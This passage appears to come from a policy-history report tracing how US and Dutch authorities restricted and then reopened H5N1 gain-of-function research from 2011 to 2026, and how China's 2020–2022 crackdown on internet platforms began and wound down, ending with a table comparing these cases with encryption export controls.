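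NIH rejected the charge. Its associate director for science policy, Amy Patterson, replied that Osterholm had misunderstood several points and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). It is unclear from the letters whether a different list of speakers would have changed any votes. But the arrangement had a weakness, because the agency that paid for the experiments also organised the meeting at which NSABB judged them.

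The NIH director accepted the board's new advice in his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012). *Nature* published the Imai paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published the Herfst paper in June. The attempt to keep the methods secret lasted about six months, from the board's first recommendation to the publication of the second paper. Nobody in the United States had to repeal anything, because the restriction was advice that others had chosen to follow.

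The day before the board's vote, the government also issued its first policy for reviewing dual-use research in the life sciences. The board had proposed such a system in 2007, but the government adopted one only about five years later, during a crisis, much as Kingdon would expect. The majority said the new policy had informed its discussion. Members may have found it easier to release the two papers once there was a procedure to catch similar projects earlier, although none of them said so.

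### An export licence for a scientific paper

The Dutch government could do more than advise, because European Union rules on dual-use exports cover technical knowledge as well as goods. The rules exempt basic research but not applied research. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop the publication of Fouchier's paper and had no other legal means of assessing its risks, so they treated sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, as an export that needed a licence.

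In early March 2012 Henk Bleker, the official responsible for agriculture and foreign trade, believed the government could block the paper by refusing the licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. Fouchier at first refused to apply, risking up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, but he eventually did. Bleker granted the licence in late April, four weeks after the American board changed its mind.

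The Erasmus Medical Center then sued to establish that scientists did not need export licences to publish. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, partly because a United Nations Security Council resolution obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. The judges reasoned that Erasmus had no case because it had received its licence, so the lower court should never have heard it. The Dutch government saw the outcome as a vindication.

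No final judgment established whether the bird flu work was basic research or whether the government could require a licence for a scientific article, so the most important question stayed open, as it had in Bernstein's case over encryption code. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, told Arms Control Law that most people in the field assumed the old rule still applied. A researcher who wanted a clear answer would have to go to court before obtaining a licence, and would probably delay publication for years.

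Van der Bruggen also pointed out how poorly export law fits science. In the legal dispute, Fouchier called his work basic research, but elsewhere he presented it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. A paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although readers everywhere could see it online within minutes. Fouchier had also announced his first results at Malta before anyone raised the issue of a licence. Voluntary rules had not prevented the dispute either. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for a Dutch biosecurity code of conduct adopted in 2007 and believed his project complied with it.

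The Academy proposed a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult throughout a project. The Dutch government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices already had the expertise.

### Control through funding

The NSABB had concluded that governments should deal with dual-use problems early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready to publish. A funding agency can do this by refusing to fund an experiment or by attaching conditions to the money. It does not need to censor anyone, because the results do not yet exist. But funding rules do not bind privately funded laboratories or foreign ones that take no American money.

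The table shows how the American rules developed, based on Epstein's history and, for the last row, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

| Date | Rule | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal dual-use policy | Work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins that could produce one of seven effects, such as easier spread | Funding agency weighs the risks and may refuse money |
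| February 2013 | Health department framework for H5N1 | Work expected to let H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | Department reviews the proposal against seven criteria |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | Funding stops, except for urgent needs |
| December 2017 | Health department framework for potential pandemic pathogens | Work expected to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Department reviews the proposal against eight criteria |
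| May 2024 | Government-wide policy | Similar work, including pathogens that would cause only moderate disease | Department reviews the proposal against seven criteria |
| July 2026 | Government-wide ban | Work with any biological agent that risks one of seven outcomes and serious harm to society | No federal money |

The 2012 and 2013 rules both responded to the bird flu papers, though the first also covered much other research. In Epstein's view, the 2013 framework from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) became the model for its successors. It described the research that needed special scrutiny, listed criteria that a proposal had to meet, and gave the decision to officials above the agency that wanted to fund the work.

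The most important of those criteria, according to Epstein, allows researchers to make a more dangerous virus only if nature could produce it too. The reason is that they would learn little about future outbreaks from a virus that would never arise in nature, but its escape could still start one. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle because it rules out pathogens that scientists invent out of the blue.

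In early 2013 Chinese health authorities reported deaths from a natural outbreak of another bird flu strain, H7N9, and in August HHS responded by extending the framework to cover it.

### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH disclosed several embarrassing lapses. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria in place of inactivated samples. Vials of smallpox virus had turned up 35 years after they should have been destroyed or removed. A laboratory had also contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1.

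These incidents happened at institutions that should have had the best safety procedures in the country, and they revived the argument about the bird flu experiments, though none involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged researchers to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, responded that researchers could do such work safely and that nobody could accurately predict its benefits.

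On 17 October 2014 the government stopped funding research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. SARS and MERS are respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Officials called the research "gain-of-function", a loose term that can cover any experiment that gives an organism new or stronger properties. The pause applied to every federal agency, although only HHS had funded the bird flu studies. An agency head could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

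Epstein attributes the pause to the accidents, and the timing supports him. The pause comes closer than any other step in this history to Birkland's focusing event, with visible failures, wide publicity and a decision within about three months. But the accidents don't explain why officials paused work on enhanced viruses, since mishandled anthrax was a reason to improve the handling of anthrax. They chose that work because the dispute of 2011 and 2012 had already marked it as the most alarming kind of research, and because the Cambridge Working Group was asking for a halt.

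On 24 September, less than a month before the pause, the White House issued a policy requiring research institutions to oversee dual-use work. Officials had published a draft for comment in 2013, before the accidents, so the policy did not begin as a response to them, though the timing suggests it did.

### The end of the pause in 2017

The pause was to last until the government had completed a broad review and adopted a new policy. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held two symposia, in December 2014 and March 2016. A contractor, Gryphon Scientific, delivered an analysis of risks and benefits in April 2016, and the NSABB made its recommendations a month later.

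The board proposed to define risky research by its expected result. Earlier rules had listed particular viruses, so work on an unlisted virus could escape scrutiny however dangerous the outcome. Under the proposal, a project would need special review if researchers could reasonably expect it to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. Some scientists objected that nobody can know a new pathogen's properties before making it. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on predictions of their results.

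The White House science office published guidance based on these recommendations on 9 January 2017, eleven days before Barack Obama left office. HHS put it into effect that December, under Donald Trump, ending the pause for its own research after more than three years. The pause ended because officials in both administrations had completed the promised procedure. Neither an accident nor an election explains the change, and no finding had settled the scientists' argument about risk.

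The procedure was then rarely used. By 2024 HHS had reviewed four proposals under it. It approved two with changes to reduce the risks, funded only the less sensitive parts of a third and rejected the fourth. The small number surprised people who had helped design the policy, according to Epstein. He compares it with a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some respondents may have misunderstood the definition, which is narrow, or most of the relevant research may have been escaping review.

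### COVID-19 and the policy of May 2024

The COVID-19 pandemic began in late 2019 in Wuhan, China, home to a leading coronavirus laboratory, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH had helped pay for research at the institute. Many virologists conclude that the virus came from an animal, probably by way of a market, while others suspect that it came from the laboratory. Epstein judged in 2025 that there was no definitive evidence for either view. NIH has stated that the viruses in the project it funded were too different from the pandemic virus to have produced it.

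The political argument was about whether NIH should have allowed the project. The agency had decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 procedure applied to it. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that met the official threshold for special review.

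In February 2022 HHS asked the NSABB to review the rules again. Before the board had finished, Congress passed a law in December 2022 that instructed the White House science office to establish or update a policy for reviewing federally funded research on enhanced pathogens. The law also gave the office the power to bind other agencies, whereas in 2017 it could only make recommendations. Congress could have extended control to privately funded research but did not.

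The resulting policy, published on 6 May 2024, merged the separate rules for dual-use research and potential pandemic pathogens. It lowered the threshold to include viruses that would cause moderate disease, since COVID-19 had shown how much damage a virus of modest virulence could do. It also removed the exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. Epstein was surprised that the new criteria left out the requirement that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. He worries that scientists could now justify almost any risk by appealing to the unknown future value of basic knowledge.

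The pandemic drove this tightening even though its cause had not been established. The possibility of a laboratory accident and doubts about how NIH had applied its rules led both the board and Congress to return to the subject. The 2017 procedure relied on a narrow definition and on officials' discretion in applying it, and fewer people trusted that discretion after the Wuhan outbreak.

### The order of May 2025

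The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order required agencies to suspend funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and to replace the policy. NIH issued its first instructions on 7 May and, on 18 June, further instructions on terminating or suspending projects.

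According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the US government suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

A change of government contributed to this reversal. There had been no new accident like those of 2014, and no one had yet applied the 2024 policy, so it could not have failed. When the full replacement came out in July 2026, the NIH director presented it as fulfilling a promise he had made at his Senate confirmation hearing (NIH, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

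But the election does not fully explain the change, because Trump's first administration had reopened this funding in 2017. Between the two decisions, the pandemic had turned a specialist question into a partisan one. The Biden administration was also moving towards tighter rules, so a different election result would probably have led to stricter review, whereas the new government replaced review with prohibition.

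### The funding ban of July 2026

The policy of 20 July 2026 prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or better able to evade immunity, and recreating an extinct one. They closely match the seven effects that triggered a review under the 2012 policy. That policy covered only 15 listed agents and led to a risk assessment rather than a refusal of funding, while the new one covers every biological agent.

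Research that might produce one of these outcomes, but has no substantial risk of doing so, can still receive money once a new independent body confirms that the ban does not cover it. The policy also prohibits funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". An institution that breaks the rules, or a researcher who fails to recognise and report a forbidden result, can lose existing grants and access to federal life sciences money for up to five years.

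The policy bans experiments that carry a "substantial risk" of an outcome and requires review of those that "could potentially result" in the same outcome, a line that is hard to draw. Under a footnote, officials should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical treatments, which is hard to reconcile with an outright ban. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of such research, told Huxiu's source that in practice the policy could be either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

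The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) objected that the broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. One of its officers argued for investing in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. These critics have an interest in research funding, but that is a weaker reason to dismiss Lipsitch's doubts.

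The ban does not forbid publication, although journal editors "could consider" stricter checks and a grant may oblige researchers to warn a publisher before submitting a paper. Purely computational work remains eligible for funding, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor advances that combine biology and AI. The ban does not cover privately funded laboratories, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research. However, institutions that take federal money must report relevant projects they fund from other sources.

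The government reused an existing law for a new purpose. The July policy, which bans much of this research, rests partly on a provision of a December 2022 law that Congress passed to ensure the research was reviewed consistently.

#### Stopping first and writing the rules later

Agencies had 90 days from 20 July 2026, until 18 October, to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the review body exist. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to appoint their own reviewers. NIH has also proposed extending laboratory safety guidelines, which now cover genetic engineering, to all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, 2026). The comment period on that draft closed on 19 October.

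In 2025 and 2026, as in the earlier episodes, research was halted long before the government issued a policy for resuming it. The researchers' halt of January 2012 was supposed to last 60 days, but HHS took 13 months to issue the framework for funding such work. The pause of October 2014 lasted 38 months. The suspension of May 2025 preceded the policy meant to replace it by more than 14 months. Each halt took a single announcement, because a funder only has to withhold money, but restarting the research required officials to agree on which experiments were too dangerous.

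## China's crackdown on internet platforms and its end, 2020 to 2025

For most of the 2010s the Chinese government let internet companies try new businesses before it wrote rules for them. Officials called this "inclusive and prudent" regulation, and the government's annual work report endorsed it as late as May 2020. Less than six months later, regulators halted what would have been the world's largest share sale. A campaign against the whole industry followed, and in March 2022 the leadership began to call it off.

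### The years of tolerance

China's growth slowed after 2008, and its leaders wanted an economy that relied less on exports and investment and more on consumption and innovation. Online platforms, which connect buyers with sellers or users with one another, promised more consumption and innovation. Angela Huyue Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2022) describes how the State Council, China's cabinet, launched an "Internet Plus" plan in 2015, and ministries and local governments followed with tax breaks and start-up incubators. The state also blocked many of the platforms' foreign rivals. By 2020 China accounted for more than half of the world's online retail sales.

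The e-commerce company Alibaba built Alipay to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrived, so that strangers could trade with each other. No law clearly allowed a private company to do this, but regulators tolerated it. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, said he was prepared to go to jail over Alipay. The central bank legalised such services in 2010 and gave Alipay a licence the next year. The ride-hailing company Didi also operated without clear legal permission until ministries issued rules for its industry in 2016.

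Company ownership was another grey area. China restricts foreign investment in internet businesses, so many companies set up a holding company abroad that foreigners could buy shares in. Contracts entitled the holding company to the Chinese business's profits. Officials neither approved nor banned this arrangement, known as a variable interest entity. Reviewing a merger that involved one might have implied that it was legal, so the antitrust authorities did not review such mergers. Alibaba and Tencent, a social media and gaming company, made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the authorities.

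Lobbying helped keep regulation light. Relatives of senior leaders and other well-connected investors held stakes in the companies, which also hired former regulators. When legislators drafted the E-Commerce Law, passed in 2018 after five years of debate, Alibaba and Tencent got their own reports to President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Keqiang, who agreed that the law should help the industry develop. The final text omitted or weakened many of the stricter duties for platforms.

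Zhang thinks regulators were also afraid to act, because their superiors wanted growth and Xi's anti-corruption campaign had made officials wary of taking initiative. Lizhi Liu, a scholar of Chinese e-commerce, thinks the lack of regulation was more deliberate. In China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*, she calls the policy "strategic nonregulation" and argues that private companies took over some functions of government. In her view, the leaders knew what they were permitting and could stop permitting it when it no longer suited them.

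### Pressures under the old policy

The most alarming failures were in finance. Peer-to-peer lending websites match savers with borrowers without a bank. Existing regulations did not cover them, and their number grew from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015. One of the largest, Ezubao, turned out to be paying old investors with new investors' money. More than 900,000 people lost almost 50 billion yuan, and protests broke out in 34 cities. By late 2020 regulators had all but closed the sector.

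A related worry was Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that ran Alipay. It arranged small loans for hundreds of millions of people and businesses, but banks supplied almost 98% of the money. Ant could gain from arranging more loans while the banks bore most of the losses. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, might have to rescue those banks. It had been drafting stricter rules since 2018. Ant called itself a technology company, although financial services brought in almost 90% of its revenue.

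Other complaints concerned market power. In 2015 the retailer JD.com told the antitrust authority that Alibaba was making merchants choose between the two companies' sites, a practice known as "choose one from two". Officials applied weaker laws with low maximum fines, and companies paid the fines and continued the practices. Platforms also angered the public for reasons that had little to do with competition. Delivery companies' software set such tight deadlines that riders had accidents, and Didi suspended a car-sharing service in 2018 after drivers murdered passengers.

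The agencies that could have acted had overlapping powers and competing aims. Three bodies shared antitrust enforcement until 2018, when the government merged their antitrust work into the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). The securities regulator hurried Ant's share sale through because it would showcase Shanghai's new stock market for technology companies, while the central bank wanted to regulate Ant as a financial group.

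### Jack Ma's speech and the halted listing

On 24 October 2020, the day after Ant set the price of its shares, Ma spoke at a finance conference in Shanghai. In the translation by Interconnected, a technology newsletter, he compared the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank safety, to a "seniors club". He accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral. He argued that China did not need to worry about systemic financial risk because it basically had no financial system. He complained that regulators around the world had eliminated risk for their own departments and left the economy exposed to it. He twice cited Xi in support.

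Two days later, the financial outlet Caixin published a sharp reply, *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (2020). On 31 October, a newspaper affiliated with the central bank began three days of commentaries rebutting Ma point by point. The same day, a committee that coordinated the financial regulators under Vice Premier Liu He decided that the same rules should apply to all similar financial business.

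On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules for online lenders. A lender would have to put up at least 30% of any loan it funded jointly with a bank. Ant had been contributing about 2%, so it would need about 15 times as much of its own money to lend the same amount.

The listing stopped the next day, two days before trading was due to start. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group* (2020) said that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions for offering and listing" because of the meeting with regulators and the changed rules. Reports of the sale's size range from $35 billion in Fortune (2020) to $37 billion in Reuters' *Ant Group's US$37b listing suspended in Shanghai and HK* (2020).

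The official reason had some substance. Investors had valued Ant as a technology company, and the 30% rule would have made it more like a bank. But regulators already knew how Ant lent money when they approved the share sale. In Zhang's account, the speech offended senior leaders, and the regulators, who had held back until then, reported the problem to the top leadership. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi himself stopped the sale.

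### The change in party language

On 11 December 2020 the Politburo, the group of about 25 people who lead the Communist Party, promised to "prevent capital from expanding in a disorderly fashion" (translated in Pekingnology's newsletter item *Politburo meeting calls for "reinforcing anti-monopoly"*). The newsletter described the statement as unprecedented at such a high level, and South China Morning Post's *China targets monopolies in warning to keep big capital in check* reported that the Politburo had never before specifically targeted the "expansion of capital". Later that month the annual conference that sets economic priorities listed the task among its key goals for the first time, according to Wang (2021), *Preventing the disorderly expansion of capital*, on the state broadcaster CGTN.

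The word "disorderly" left room for businesses the party still wanted. *Monopoly in government's crosshair now* (2020), a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, assured readers that capital could continue its normal development and that the government supported innovative platforms. In March 2021 Xi chaired a party meeting that promised to give "equal importance to development and regulation", in Pekingnology's translation.

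The new vocabulary appeared five weeks after the Ant decision, too late to warn Ant's investors. It was more useful as a warning of what followed, because it came before the investigation of Alibaba and the main actions against companies outside finance.

### The campaign spreads

| Date | Target | Measure | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2020 | Ant | Share sale of about $35 billion suspended | Shanghai Stock Exchange, after talks with four financial regulators |
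| 10 April 2021 | Alibaba | Fine of almost $2.8 billion | SAMR |
| 2 July 2021 | Didi | Cybersecurity review, then removal from app stores | Cyberspace Administration |
| 24 July 2021 | Private tutoring | Ban on profit from teaching school subjects | Party and State Council |
| 30 August 2021 | Online games | Three hours in a normal week for under-18s | Publishing regulator |
| 8 October 2021 | Meituan (food delivery) | Fine of about $530 million | SAMR |
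| 21 July 2022 | Didi | Fine of about $1.2 billion | Cyberspace Administration |
| 7 July 2023 | Ant | Fine of almost $1 billion | Central bank and securities regulator |

SAMR opened its case against Alibaba on 24 December 2020, over the same "choose one from two" practice that JD.com had complained about in 2015. Large cases of this kind could take years, but SAMR fined Alibaba in under four months, and the company thanked the regulator. Soon afterwards four ministries called in 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct similar behaviour. All of them publicly promised to do so.

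Didi's offence was to sell shares in the United States after the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had reportedly urged it to examine its data security first. American regulators were then demanding access to Chinese companies' audit papers. The Chinese agency began its review two days after Didi's shares started trading in New York, and later drafted rules requiring companies with large amounts of personal data to pass a security review before listing abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had already shelved plans to sell shares after similar warnings.

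The tutoring ban went furthest because it abolished a business model. Companies teaching school subjects had to become non-profit organisations and could no longer raise money on the stock market. The government said it wanted to reduce pupils' workload and parents' costs. The publishing regulator tightened an existing limit on gaming by minors, from 90 minutes on an ordinary day to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. It also approved no new games between late July 2021 and April 2022.

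### Zhang's explanation

In her article and her book *High Wire* (2024), Zhang tries to explain why Chinese regulation swings so widely. She calls the theory in the article the "HAPPY" model, after five features: a hierarchical system, adaptable leaders, parochial regulators, pliant companies and a public that must "yelp" to be heard. Hierarchy matters most because it gives the other four their effect.

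Regulation in China starts late because the leaders set goals, such as growth through innovation, and decide officials' careers. A regulator who raises problems with a favoured industry takes a personal risk, so the leaders are slow to hear of them. Companies also lobby the leaders directly and exploit gaps between agencies. In another country public anger might force regulators to act, but in China censorship keeps most complaints quiet until people protest in the street.

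When a crisis gets the leaders' attention, the same hierarchy produces an overreaction. Every agency has an incentive to be strict, because strictness shows loyalty and brings bigger budgets and wider powers. In January 2021 the central bank threatened in draft payment rules to break up dominant companies, although it does not enforce the antitrust law, which does not provide for breakups as a punishment. SAMR attached sixteen non-binding requests to the Alibaba fine, on matters such as data protection and service to merchants. Chinese courts seldom restrain regulators, and companies seldom sue. In the United States, by contrast, a federal judge threw out two antitrust cases against Facebook in June 2021 despite strong public pressure.

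Zhang finds the same sequence in Wuhan, where local officials suppressed doctors' early warnings about COVID-19 before the central government imposed a drastic lockdown. She builds on work by Sebastian Heilmann and Elizabeth Perry, who trace China's improvised policymaking to the party's years of guerrilla war.

Zhang's explanation of the retreat is less developed. In 2022 she wrote only that the cost of a heavy-handed approach "may cause regulators to relax". Her book *High Wire* replaces the five features with three that reinforce one another: hierarchy, volatility and fragility. According to Yeo's review in Pacific Affairs, erratic enforcement damages confidence in the market, and the authorities use that damage to justify more intervention. In a Project Syndicate interview that appears in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang describes repeated cycles of easing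 and tightening. Lost confidence could therefore lead to more control or to less, and her model does not show which.

The claim that leaders lacked information is also weaker for finance than for other areas. They created Liu He's committee in 2017 because they were worried about financial risk, and the central bank published draft rules for financial groups like Ant before the speech. It seems more likely that the leaders knew enough about Ant and had chosen growth. Baumgartner and Jones's idea that attention is scarce fits this better than a lack of information does, though the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

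Yeo, a political scientist at Kyung Hee University in Seoul, finds it paradoxical that Zhang depicts the Cyberspace Administration as short of resources and capacity, yet also as a politically powerful regulator above the others. But Yeo credits the book with showing that local governments, courts and the platforms themselves carry out much of the regulation, even under a leader as dominant as Xi.

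### Other explanations

#### Punishment of one man

Many Western reports treated the Ant decision as revenge on Jack Ma. The timing supports this view, since regulators stopped Ant's share sale ten days after his speech and turned to Alibaba the following month. In its *January 2021 Trade Bulletin* (2021), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, still saw Ma's companies as the main targets, though it noted that regulators had promised a wider crackdown in 2021.

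That wider crackdown is the best evidence against the personal explanation, because Ma's speech cannot account for the treatment of Didi or for a ban on tutoring companies. The central bank was also preparing its rules for Ant before he spoke. If he had stayed silent, Ant would probably have sold its shares in November and faced tighter regulation afterwards. The speech was the trigger, and it mainly affected the timing and the humiliation.

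A related theory is that a struggle among the elite caused the crackdown. The Wall Street Journal reported that an investigation before Ant's planned listing had found politically connected investors behind the company's complicated ownership. HKU Bulletin (2022), a University of Hong Kong magazine, contrasts this theory with Zhang's emphasis on hierarchy. There is little public evidence either way.

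#### Ordinary antitrust enforcement

American and European authorities were also pursuing large technology companies in 2020 and 2021, and China may simply have been catching up. The Alibaba case fits this view because it concerned a competitor's long-standing complaint. SAMR's antitrust bureau also gained a higher rank in November 2021, with plans to grow from about 40 officials to 150, which suggests that enforcement was meant to last.

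But the authorities were lenient on mergers and acquisitions, where ordinary enforcement would have mattered most. They fined companies no more than 500,000 yuan for each past acquisition they had failed to report, and did not undo any of the deals. In July 2021 SAMR blocked a merger of two game-streaming companies but let Tencent buy China's second-largest search engine without conditions. Zhang told Project Syndicate, in the interview carried by The Strategist, that the crackdown seems to have strengthened the dominant companies. The rules on tutoring and children's gaming were not about competition.

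#### Ideology and "common prosperity"

In August 2021, Xi gave new prominence to "common prosperity", the party's slogan for sharing wealth more evenly. Companies had already begun to respond to the pressure. Meituan's chief executive had pledged $2.27 billion of his shares to good causes, and Tencent had promised about $7.7 billion for social and environmental projects. A newspaper affiliated with a state advisory body used Marx's theory of surplus value to criticise technology companies' twelve-hour days.

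Zhang accepts part of this explanation. In *High Wire* she writes that a number of seemingly random policies since 2020 share "a common desire to combat inequality". That desire explains the tutoring ban better than antitrust or financial risk does. It does less to explain why the campaign began with bank capital, or why the government relied on pledges and lower fees rather than new taxes on the platforms.

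Industrial policy was probably part of the motive too. In December 2020 the newsletter Sinocism suggested that the leadership wanted to move money and talent into "real technology innovations". That month the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, urged internet companies to aim higher than selling cabbages. Alibaba and other companies promised to spend more on cloud computing and basic technology. The discussion of *High Wire* at the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2024) describes investors moving from consumer internet companies to the "hardcore technologies" that China needs to compete with the United States.

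The measures had different motives. The central bank wanted to restrain Ant because of financial risk, while the tutoring ban owed more to social policy. Zhang's model is most useful for explaining why such different projects happened in the same year. Once the leaders had signalled that they welcomed strictness, each agency could pursue plans it already had.

### How the crackdown ended

By early 2022 the campaign had become expensive. The economy was weakening, partly because of COVID-19 lockdowns, and Chinese companies faced possible expulsion from American stock exchanges. The crackdown eventually cost the companies more than $1 trillion in market value, according to Project Syndicate's interview with Zhang.

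On 16 March 2022, after several days of falling share prices, Liu He's committee told regulators to finish correcting the large platforms' conduct as soon as possible, through "standardised, transparent and predictable" regulation. It also told them to consult the financial authorities before announcing any policy that could move the markets. The same committee's decision in October 2020 had prepared the way for action against Ant. The Politburo endorsed the change in policy in April 2022.

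The largest remaining penalties came after the change of direction. The Cyberspace Administration fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan in July 2022, after the company had delisted from New York. Didi's app could accept new users again in January 2023. Ant paid about 7.1 billion yuan in July 2023, six months after Ma had given up control of the company. Regulators announced that they had dealt with most of the financial platforms' problems and would move to routine supervision. Because these fines ended existing investigations, using them to date the turning point would place it more than a year too late.

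The leadership had spent almost two years promising predictable rules when a publishing regulator surprised the market on 22 December 2023. Its draft rules would have banned rewards for logging in to a game every day and required limits on players' spending. Tencent and its rival NetEase lost tens of billions of dollars in market value that day. The regulator promised the next day to revise the draft, and on the following Monday it approved 105 new games. Press reports said that the official in charge had lost his post. In January the draft disappeared from the regulator's website.

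In December 2024 Ma gave a rare public speech (Chen, 2024, *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*). On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. He encouraged them to expand but still asked them to contribute to common prosperity. On 30 April the national legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May. It promises private companies equal access to markets and forbids officials to impose arbitrary fines. Its value will depend on whether companies dare to invoke it and whether courts back them, two checks that Zhang found missing in 2020.

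The government did not return to its 2019 policies. The limits on children's gaming, the ban on for-profit teaching of school subjects, and security reviews before overseas listings all remain. State-backed funds had also bought small stakes ("golden shares") in important subsidiaries of technology companies. These stakes give officials a say in decisions such as what content to remove. Zuo's *Support or regulate?* describes regulators tightening the rules on algorithms even as the People's Daily and Premier Li Qiang backed the platform economy.

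Regulators intervened again in 2025, this time over competition. Caixin's *China's Tech Price Wars Demand a Smarter Referee* (2025) recounts how they stepped in that summer as JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba spent heavily on subsidies for fast delivery. In October the authorities began a campaign against self-defeating competition, with a trial in hotels and restaurants. Caixin's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) mentions a published list of 49 forbidden practices. With such a list, companies can know the rules in advance, which Ant and Didi largely could not. So far this looks more like the routine supervision promised in 2022 than a second crackdown.

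### What carries over to technology

The most widely applicable lesson is that a crackdown can start quickly, before any new law is passed. The authorities halted Ant's listing within ten days of the speech, and they needed no new legislation for the first year's measures. They already had a 2008 antitrust law and 2020 cybersecurity review rules, and they could summon a company's managers at any time.

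The retreat from the platform crackdown is harder to generalize to restrictions on published research or open-weight models. Investors reacted to each measure against platforms within hours, and the losses affected savings, jobs and tax revenue. Restricting research or models would do harm that is slower to appear and harder to measure, such as lost foreign users or fewer outside improvements, so leaders would probably feel less pressure to relent.

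Platform regulators could also act late and still be effective, because Alibaba could change its contracts and Didi could be removed from app stores and later restored. Technical knowledge cannot be withdrawn once it has spread, so the late overreaction that Zhang's model implies would miss whatever was already in circulation.

Zhang warned in the Project Syndicate interview that lenient AI regulation "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow". In *High Wire* she also expects American caution about regulating AI to discourage strict rules in China, because China would lose ground by adopting them. Yeo is sceptical because the Cyberspace Administration tightly controls online content and Xi has insisted since 2014 that national security depends on cybersecurity. Yeo regards the conditions for a change of course as an open research question.

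The Didi case is the closest parallel to a dispute over technology, because the regulator feared that sensitive information would leave the country. But it objected to how the company handled data about passengers and roads, and did not try to stop anyone from learning how to build a ride-hailing service.

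## What set off the reversals, and similar shocks that changed nothing

The table lists answers to the seven questions for each of the three histories. The virus column covers several reversals because officials stopped and restarted that research more than once.

| Question | Encryption exports, 1999–2000 | Virus research, 2011–2026 | Chinese platforms, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before | Licences for most strong products | Public money and free publication, with no general review | Tolerance of businesses that lacked clear legal permission |
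| Underlying pressure | Foreign products and faster code-breaking, for most of a decade | Growing ability to make dangerous viruses, for about a decade | Financial risk and complaints about market power, for about five years |
| Trigger | Probably the SAFE Act nearing a House vote | Two manuscripts in 2011, laboratory accidents in 2014, a new government in 2025 | Jack Ma's speech |
| Who decided | White House and cabinet | Health officials and journals in 2011, the White House in 2014, the president in 2025 | Party leadership, reportedly Xi himself |
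| Instrument | Existing export regulations | Advice in 2011, control of funding afterwards | Existing listing, antitrust and cybersecurity rules |
| Delay | Four months from announcement to rule | About three months from the accidents to the 2014 pause | Ten days from the speech to the halted listing |
| Did it last? | Yes | Withholding lasted about six months and the pause 38 months; the 2025 suspension led to a ban | The campaign wound down from March 2022, but several rules remain |

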